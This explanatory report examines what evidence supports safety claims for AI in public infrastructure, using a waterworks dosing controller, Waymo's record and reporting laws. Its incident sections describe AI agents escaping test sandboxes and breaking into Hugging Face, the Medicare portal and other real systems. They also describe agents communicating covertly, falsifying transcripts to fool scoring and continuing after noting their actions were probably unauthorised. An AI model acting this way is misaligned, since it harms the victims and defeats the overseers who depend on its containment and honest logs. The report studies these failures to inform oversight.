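Drift can come from the plant as well as the river, for example when old pipes start to consume more chlorine. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) explain in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies, that a model's predictions can get worse while the computer's processor and memory use stay normal. They also found that many of the studies proposed monitoring tools, but fewer tested them in realistic operation.

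A simple check at the works is to compare the chlorine level a model of the plant predicts with the level a probe measures. Suppose the hourly errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1 milligrams per litre. If the errors are independent, their daily average has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and an alarm that sounds when this average is more than 0.06 above or below zero will give a false alarm about once a year. Errors in consecutive hours are often correlated, so the engineer should set the threshold from past records instead of this calculation.

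An error that grows by 0.001 a day reaches 0.06 in two months. But if the supplier adjusts the model every month to return the average error to zero, the error never shifts by more than 0.03 in a month and the alarm never sounds. The works should therefore keep the original model as a fixed reference. It should also compare January with earlier Januaries, or the alarm will go off every winter.

The alarm does not show whether the river, the pipes or the probe has changed, so the next step is a hand sample. One false alarm per works per year means ten a year across the fleet. If real drift occurs somewhere in the fleet once every two years, only about one alarm in 21 will be real, so a quick sample and a calibration check are a sensible response. If the sample confirms that conditions have moved outside those the claim covers, the backup should take over.

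### What an update does to earlier evidence

When the model, a sensor or the plant changes, some of the old evidence may still be valid. For each item, the owner has to ask whether the change could alter its result.

| Change | What to repeat | What may carry over, and on what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained AI controller | Every test stage and the 30,000 clean hours | The limiter's tests, if it faces the same mix of dangerous demands as before |
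| New make of probe for the limiter | Response time, threshold, fault tests and the 299 demands | The AI controller's hours, if it does not use that probe |
| Larger dosing pump | Threshold, simulator checks, and the tests of both the controller and the limiter | Calibration of the probes, if nobody has moved or altered them |
| New pipework | Hazard analysis, flow tests, simulator checks and any test the new flow affects | Tests of individual parts, if they still work within the tested range |
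| New screen layout | Staff drills | The records of the controller and the limiter, if the dosing software is identical |

The condition in the first row is easy to overlook. Suppose the old AI controller mostly made mistakes that raised the chlorine slowly, and the limiter caught 99 per cent of them. If retraining removes most of those mistakes but leaves a few sudden jumps that the limiter cannot catch, the limiter's failure rate will rise even though the limiter itself hasn't changed. The retrained controller might still be safer overall, but the owner can't use the old failure rate of 1 in 100 to calculate whether it is.

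Comparing the old and new versions on a year of recorded data can reduce the work of checking an update. If their doses differ noticeably in only 200 of the year's 525,600 minutes, an engineer can examine all 200. Like shadow operation, though, the comparison cannot show how the new version would respond to the effects of its own doses.

The owner can reasonably refuse an update that only saves a little chlorine, because this keeps the existing safety evidence valid. But refusing an update that closes a security hole leaves a known way in for attackers. In that case, the works could run on the backup controller while engineers test the new version.

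### Models that a vendor updates remotely

The owner can do none of this without knowing that the software has changed. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. They advise buyers to ask whether it can run without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to keep control over when AI features are on. They also want vendors to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

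The waterworks' contract could require the vendor to name each release, explain what changed, and wait for the owner's approval before installing it. The owner also needs a copy of the previous version in case the new one has to be removed. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, staff can send it the same 500 sets of readings every morning and compare the doses with stored answers. A fixed controller should return exactly the same doses, so any difference points to an unannounced change. A language model often gives varying answers to the same question, so its owner would have to compare error rates instead.

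Approved updates should reach one works before the others. Suppose a bad update makes every copy of the AI controller overdose the first time its river turns dirty. If all ten works receive the update at once, the limiters will have to stop at least ten overdoses, with about a 10 per cent chance that at least one limiter fails. If one works tries it first and the river there turns dirty during the trial, the chance is 1 per cent. The trial has to last long enough to include dirty water, because the fault appears only then.

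### Waymo's record on the road

The fullest public record of an AI system operating in public spaces comes from Waymo. By June 2026, its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. For comparison with human drivers, it uses police records and estimated mileage from the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

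The figures cover crashes regardless of who was at fault. The last column gives the 95 per cent Poisson interval calculated from Waymo's counts, assuming the human rate is exact.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent fewer | 85 to 99 per cent fewer |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent fewer | 79 to 85 per cent fewer |
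| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent fewer | 77 to 85 per cent fewer |

The interval in the first row is wide because it depends on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. The human rate is also uncertain. For the any-injury benchmark, Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. That figure is a national estimate without a simple interval, and Waymo acknowledges that the true figure may differ between cities.

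Insurance claims avoid some of these difficulties. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers.

More independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75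 per cent.

The reduction varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 3 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. The size of the reduction also depends heavily on the human benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy streets, whereas Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area and cover a different period. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than its own benchmark and 76 per cent fewer than theirs, though the second figure is based on only about five Waymo crashes.

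Teoh and colleagues point out that their judgements about the reports were subjective and that nearly half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Their results may not apply to new cities or to other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage data. They also say that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a system "safe", because some human drivers are drunk or distracted. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a related concern, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

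For a utility, the most important limitation is that Waymo combines miles driven on many software releases. The company says that separating them by release would weaken the statistics, and that it relies on a separate safety review before each release. It also says it has too few miles to compare deaths alone. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's service as a whole has caused fewer injuries than human driving would have, but weaker evidence about the latest release.

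### The school-bus recall

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the problem to software releases from 20 August onward. This suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, the millions of miles driven on earlier releases could not have revealed it.

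According to the recall report, Waymo's field monitoring identified the event, but NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator's investigation in October. The case also led the Austin school district to review footage from its buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the district reported 19 incidents. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

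In December Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's count of incidents had reached 24 by mid-January. One of the later incidents had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

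The driving software had detected that the car might need to wait, so testing that software alone could have missed this failure. The safety claim also has to cover the remote assistants, with separate evidence of their error rate on such questions.

None of this would show up in a crash rate unless a car hit somebody. When Waymo announced the recall, its safety chief cited the company's good record on pedestrian injuries, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. That record is relevant to the cars' overall safety, but it is little evidence of how they behave around school buses. The useful denominator is the number of stopped school buses the cars met, which is tiny compared with the miles they drove.

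### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to proceed. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that requests piled up and some cars waited in the road.

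The problem arose because many cars depended on the same small group of people at the same time. A test with one car at one dark signal would probably not have revealed it, and the average number of requests per mile in normal service gave little warning. An owner can look for this kind of problem by recording the largest number of requests in any ten minutes, as well as the average.

Ten waterworks could share a weakness if one control room supports them all. If each works spent 1 per cent of its time on its backup controller, and those periods were independent, two particular works would need help at the same time for only about an hour a year. But a regional flood could put all ten on their backup controllers in the same hour, and the control room should practise for that.

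### How far the example applies to utilities

Waymo can count injuries because its cars face ordinary traffic millions of times a week. Human drivers would have had about 1,000 injury crashes over the same mileage, so a large improvement is easy to see. Ten waterworks at the claimed rate would have a 42 per cent chance of running for ten years without an overdose, so their owner has to rely instead on counts of dangerous demands and regular tests of the limiter.

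A road crash usually injures a few people, whereas one overdose can reach a whole town before anyone takes a sample. A fleet operator can improve its software after a minor crash, but a utility may have no minor overdoses to learn from. It may lack a good benchmark too, since conventional dosing systems also cause too few overdoses to give a precise rate.

Waymo's practice of publishing counts, mileage and methods is more applicable to other infrastructure than its results are. Outsiders could repeat the calculation with a different benchmark because those data were public. A group of water companies could likewise publish the hours the AI system was in control and the number of dangerous demands for each site and software version. They would also need someone outside the company to look for failures, as the Austin school district did with its bus cameras. A public health laboratory could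 do this by taking its own water samples at unannounced times.

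## Using incidents and near misses as evidence

A single harmful overdose would disprove a vendor's statement that the AI controller cannot cause one, but would not by itself disprove the waterworks' claim, which allows one overdose per million hours. At a single works that meets the claim, the chance of an overdose in the first year is just under 1 per cent, so an overdose then would be strong evidence that the real rate is higher. But a supplier with a hundred such works has a 58 per cent chance of at least one overdose in any given year. The total hours of operation are therefore needed to judge how strongly an overdose counts against the claim.

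Near misses provide evidence sooner than accidents do. If the dose limiter at a water treatment works fails on 1 dangerous demand in 100, the works will have about 99 near misses for every overdose, and each can expose a false assumption before anyone drinks overdosed water. An empty incident log is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody was checking for incidents.

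### What to do after an event

One night, slime builds up on the waterworks' turbidity meter, which then shows very dirty water. The AI controller raises the chlorine dose, the limiter acts at 4.4 milligrams per litre, and the concentration peaks at 4.8. Nobody is harmed, but the owner should still take five steps.

1. Preserve the evidence before anyone restarts or cleans anything. This means copying the readings, doses, alarms, settings and software version to a place the AI system cannot reach. A helpful technician who wipes the meter destroys the best clue.
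2. Establish which assumption failed. The assumption register says that sensors and data are sound, and lists calibration records as the evidence. The engineer also has to explain why those records looked fine.
3. Ask where else the safety case relies on that assumption. The detector for unusual inputs uses the same meter, and so may nine other works.
4. Amend or withdraw the claim. Until the works has a second turbidity meter, the claim should not cover the AI controller at all, and the backup controller should dose the water.
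5. Verify the repair. After fitting the second meter, an engineer fouls one of them on purpose and checks that the backup takes over.

Someone outside the supplier's team should lead the investigation. If the incident involves an AI agent, investigators need to ask extra questions. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants them to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived people or colluded with other copies of itself, and whether the planned countermeasures would address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months, and suggests a narrower one first to release the basic facts.

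### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. OpenAI assumed that the agents could not reach the internet or one another, and that they could use an internal server only to get software packages.

OpenAI's technical report describes how these assumptions failed. From 8 July, agents used the package server to exchange messages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They found login credentials that other people had exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

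Near misses had been occurring for two months. In May, agents left each other notes on the same server and reached the internet through it, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test and its improvised message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the server, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

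After the crash, OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, blocked the vulnerable paths and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day. The repair had addressed particular flaws but not the broader failed assumption that agents could use the server only to install software. If OpenAI had asked where else the tests relied on that assumption, it might have kept them switched off. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash did not know how significant the message board was.

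Cleaning the server also left the model unchanged. The agents that rebuilt the message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account, reports that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. Verifying the repair therefore required testing the model as well as the server.

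OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and access to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which excluded the events in May, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. It states that the report discloses any redactions important to its conclusions.

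This was unusually good access for outsiders, but the investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned remedies, so a buyer can't cite METR's report as evidence that they work.

The logs were not fully reliable. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, because they wrongly expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained their answers. The investigators also emphasised different motives for the same incident. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, whereas METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

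The counts also don't give a failure rate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Those 700 were not independent failures, because agents recruited one another. The kind of task also mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. A utility that wants to know how an agent behaves under pressure should count the impossible tasks in its tests, because even many easy tasks reveal very little about this.

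### The breaches that Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own tests relied on the same kind of assumption, which applied the third step of the procedure across companies. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which Anthropic began on 23 July and which found three breaches by the next day. The earliest dated from April, and routine monitoring had missed it for about three months.

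Anthropic's Claude models took part in hacking exercises that an outside company, Irregular, helped to run. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked. In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude broke into the real company in four runs. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

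The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, continued its attack. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they cannot show that newer models are safer.

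Anthropic investigated with Irregular, and both had an interest in the result. In July, Anthropic was also discussing an independent review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

The breaches occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, even if its task gave it no reason to look outside. If, for example, only 600 runs had both an open connection and a target that Claude could not reach, the rate under those conditions would be one in 100. The second rate is the relevant one for a safety claim, and calculating it would require a count of those runs.

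### The Medicare portal

The case closest to a public service occurred on 19 June, when an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, not taking part in a hacking exercise. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament.

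No sealed sandbox separated the agent from the portal. Containment appears to have depended on the agent doing only ordinary research and the portal giving anonymous visitors only public statistics. But the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public page. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

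| | Break-in | Who found it first | When the developer told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Anthropic, by 24 July | 27 July, for those it could reach |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September |

The warning to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw it about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in. They rated the incident "low impact", which may fairly describe the damage, but it was important evidence because it showed that an agent could break into a public service while doing an ordinary office task.

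OpenAI reviewed its own records, while Services Australia examined its logs with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the prime minister's department later ran a wider government review with several other bodies, including Services Australia itself, and the government published 18 recommendations but not the findings. Engineers at other agencies therefore cannot see which assumptions the reviewers found to be false.

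Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Of the four victims for which there is a record of how the intrusion was detected, only Hugging Face noticed it on its own. The sample is tiny, but it is enough to show that an absence of reports from victims is poor evidence that agents stay within their authority.

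### Bad configuration or a new kind of behaviour?

LeCun attributed the year's AI incidents to people building leaky sandboxes, and the developers' own accounts partly support him. Anthropic calls its breaches "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated". Fortune (2026) also quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis and found that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

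If this reading is right, a vendor's architecture may be sound and still give no protection at a particular site. The claim "Our agent runs in a sandbox" describes only the design, so the buyer needs the connection checks from the assumption register to be run on the installed system and repeated after each change.

Bengio interprets the agents as misaligned. This is consistent with how they kept trying impossible tasks and tampered with records. Some agents continued after writing that their actions were probably unauthorised. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the world. One of the outside investigators gave a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last warning shot we get.

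This reading undermines the arithmetic behind layered protection. If a barrier has 10,000 possible routes through it and somebody has left one open, a faulty program that tries a single route at random gets through 1 time in 10,000. An agent that tries 200 new routes an hour gets through within 50 hours, and 700 such agents pooling their results could do it in under 5 minutes. Adding a second barrier of the same kind reduces the faulty program's chance to 1 in 100 million, but only doubles the time a single agent needs.

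OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls. This is good advice, but it doesn't justify multiplying the controls' failure rates, as the waterworks does for its AI controller and limiter. An extra control mainly gives people time to respond to a persistent agent. It helps only if an alarm sounds and somebody stops the agent, but on 27 June the test continued after the alarm sounded.

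The configuration reading explains most of what happened in Anthropic's tests. It explains the Hugging Face case much less well, because those agents found previously unknown flaws and returned by a new route after a repair. Both readings rule out the claim that an agent's architecture prevents it from acting outside its instructions.

### Incidents with AI in control of equipment

These agents were taking tests or doing research, not running a plant, and they had fewer safeguards than their developers' products have. They broke into computers rather than operating plant equipment. OpenAI reports that in a later test, its production setup cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incidents are relevant to a utility that plans to connect an agent to its network or worries about attackers who have one, but they provide no evidence about how often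 a small dosing controller sets a harmful dose.

Documented harm from AI in direct control of equipment comes mostly from road vehicles, and public records contain hardly any cases of a learned controller causing harm at a waterworks or power station. The best-known failures of automation in public services, such as the British air traffic failure of 2023, involved conventional software. The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence of safety, because few plants may have given AI direct control, and an investigator who finds a fouled probe might record a sensor fault without mentioning the model that acted on its reading.

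Road vehicles also show how an incomplete report can mislead. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. She was seriously injured.

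Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Staff also played officials a video of the crash without describing what it showed, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted submitting a false report.

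An account of the crash that leaves out the dragging suggests that a human driver caused it and that Cruise's car could hardly have avoided it. The false assumption would then seem to be about other road users. The full account shows that the car could not be relied on to recognise what it had hit, or to stay still when a person might be underneath. Every car in the fleet had the same software, and Cruise recalled all 950. A table of crashes per million miles would be the same under either account, because both describe one crash.

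The waterworks' contract should therefore give the owner the original logs, instead of a summary that the supplier writes after an event.

### What the law requires operators to report

Reporting rules determine which events outsiders ever learn about. Three sets of rules show how much the triggers differ.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | A serious incident with a high-risk AI system, such as a death, serious harm to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for the infrastructure disruption |
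| NHTSA's standing order on automated driving | A crash, with the timing set by severity | 5 days for the most serious, monthly for lesser ones |
| US Department of Energy rules for the grid | A disturbance above a set size, such as the uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts for 15 minutes | 1 hour for the most urgent |

The EU AI Act covers the waterworks most directly. It classes AI as high-risk when the AI serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity, including a component whose malfunction would endanger health. The Act's high-risk rules take effect in stages, so an owner should check when the duty begins for a given system. To protect evidence, Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

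Its threshold is high, though. If the AI controller's mistakes shut off a town's water for a day without making anyone ill, the owner could argue that the disruption was not irreversible. The 99 near misses that precede an average overdose do not count. The American road order also covers crashes but not near misses, so Waymo's cars could pass stopped school buses without triggering it as long as they hit nothing. The grid rules cover large disturbances whatever the cause, which avoids arguments about what counts as AI but also means that a count of the reports can't show how many involved a learned component.

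Australia had no specific duty to report AI incidents when the Medicare breach occurred. The government has accepted its review's recommendation to consider one, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this does not yet create a rule or set a start date. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee went further and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents. OpenAI told the same inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting.

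If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within 15 days of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, when the breach was in OpenAI's records but nobody had documented it. A reporting duty therefore works only if there is also a duty to look for breaches.

Even a clear legal deadline doesn't guarantee timely reports. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* summarises an official audit which found that, over six years, Services Australia processed only 27 per cent of confirmed personal data breaches within the required time.

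### Can incident databases supply a rate?

Several public databases collect AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and the OECD's monitor. Both rely heavily on news reports, so they contain events that journalists found newsworthy and are likely to omit near misses that a waterworks did not disclose. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and most of those incidents are not well known.

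The monitor's entry on Anthropic, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), shows some of the difficulties. An AI system wrote the summary. The entry is dated September, although the breaches happened between April and July and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, so a monthly chart could show a rise in the wrong month. It combines three organisations and six runs into one entry. It also attributes the breaches to misconfiguration, which is Anthropic's own explanation of a disputed cause.

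Better incident entries would still not show how much AI systems are used, so a rise in reports could reflect wider use or a change in reporting habits as easily as worse safety. For example, nobody can use news stories to calculate an hourly incident rate for AI controllers that dose water, because no public body collects their operating hours.

The databases are more useful for finding hazards. An engineer can search them for cases involving sensors, handovers and maintenance errors, then compare each case with the assumption register. One account of a fouled meter at another plant is enough to justify including a fouled meter in the next round of tests, even if nobody knows how often meters foul.

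## Deciding whether to rely on the system

The owner of the waterworks now has test results, operating records from other sites and a list of what went wrong elsewhere. Somebody still has to decide whether to let the AI controller dose the water. A few laws require particular evidence for that decision, but most of what governments have published about AI in infrastructure is advice.

### What the law requires

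The EU AI Act imposes the broadest duties. If the AI controller counts as a safety component of the water supply, its supplier will have to manage its risks, document the design and training data, build in logging and human oversight, and show suitable accuracy and robustness. The owner will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the controller, and keep the logs. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

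The EU AI Act sets no maximum failure rate, and suppliers of AI systems for infrastructure normally check their own compliance. A declaration of conformity therefore does not prove that anyone independent has examined the system, so the owner should secure access to the technical documentation in the contract.

Power generators operating in Europe must work out which of their systems are high-risk, according to a legal briefing from Mondaq (2026). Their suppliers may disagree with the classification. The Act's recitals describe safety components as protecting people or equipment without being necessary for the infrastructure to function, and give a water-pressure monitor as an example. A supplier could argue that a dosing controller doesn't fit this description, because a waterworks can't function without dosing. But the Act's definition also includes any component whose failure endangers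 health, which fits the AI controller.

American power companies must meet reliability standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces. The standards weren't written for AI, but any AI system with access to the grid's critical computers must satisfy their rules on access control, change management and vulnerability assessment. Mondaq warns that compliance may be difficult when a model changes often, and that even unintentional violations can bring substantial penalties. A utility that lets a vendor retrain a model every month could therefore break the rules even if the model makes no bad decisions.

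In aviation and nuclear power, operators generally need a regulator's approval before they use safety-critical equipment. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and favours an incremental approach. The FAA's European counterpart, EASA, limited its 2024 guidance to AI that assists people or works alongside them, and left more autonomous systems for later. Also in 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint considerations that take account of both the consequences of an AI failure and the system's autonomy. An applicant should ask the regulator for its current position and agree on the evidence before building anything.

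### What governments and industry only advise

CISA and ASD's ACSC published voluntary joint guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025. They advise owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. If it would not, owners should test the AI on separate equipment before using it in the live plant, and keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing.

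The advice that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions is based on concerns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible data. The advice still allows a language model to summarise maintenance records. But an engineer needs to check the original records, because a summary that omits a failed calibration could lead her to a bad safety decision.

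America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans a guide, or profile, that applies its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to infrastructure. The concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists subjects such as deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and gradual rather than sudden loss of performance, but sets no thresholds. NIST is inviting operators and suppliers to help develop the profile (*AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*) and is revising the underlying framework (*AI Risk Management Framework*). Until NIST publishes the profile, no vendor can comply with it. A vendor might instead cite the preliminary draft of NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), but that document is about cybersecurity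 and would not establish that the chlorine level is safe.

On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other American agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the practices define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls. The definition excludes actions that an attacker prompted. If a malicious email tricked an agent into opening a valve, the vendor could truthfully report no control incidents, even though the agent had acted outside its authority. A utility's contract should use a definition that covers unauthorized actions whatever their cause.

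ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, so searches for newer American guidance should include both terms.

The power industry is preparing its own scheme. In August, EPRI (2026), a nonprofit energy research organisation, announced SAFERai.power, which will include a risk framework, an open-source assessment tool and "evidence packages", templates for the evidence that the supplier and the utility must each provide. A common format would help a utility compare bids and notice what one leaves out. But the founding members include Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell AI products, and many utilities that may want to use them. NERC is also a member, but that does not mean it will accept a completed template as proof of compliance.

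State utility commissions regulate many American utilities, but Mondaq reports that none had addressed AI in utility operations by August 2026. Only Arizona's commission had opened a formal inquiry, in which it asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning.

| Source | Legal force | Evidence required or requested | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
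| EU AI Act | Law, with infrastructure duties from 2 December 2027 | Risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | The supplier, subject to checks by national authorities |
| NERC standards | Binding on the US grid | Access control, change management and vulnerability assessment | NERC, with enforcement by FERC |
| Aviation and nuclear regulators | Approval binding; guidance on AI mostly advisory | A safety justification for the particular use | The regulator |
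| CISA and ASD's ACSC | Advice | Tests away from the live plant, logs, thresholds for returning to non-AI control | The operator |
| NIST's infrastructure profile | Advice in preparation | Not yet settled | Nobody yet |
| SAFERai.power | Industry scheme in preparation | Risk files from the supplier and the utility | The utility that uses the scheme |
| US state utility commissions | No guidance on operational AI by August 2026 | Nothing specific to AI | Nobody |

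### Common faults in safety cases

Because so few authorities examine the evidence, the owner must be able to judge a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies, most of them about AI. It found that safety cases often claimed a system was no worse than a baseline without showing that anyone had assured the baseline. Many relied on stress tests or simulated attacks without stating how independent, recent or repeatable the tests were. At most 10 per cent of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in service.

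The studies date from August 2025 or earlier, and many describe methods rather than working systems, so the figures may not reflect what suppliers now provide. The same faults could still plausibly occur at the waterworks. For example, nobody can check a claim that the new system is "no worse than the old controller" without knowing how often the old controller overdosed the water.

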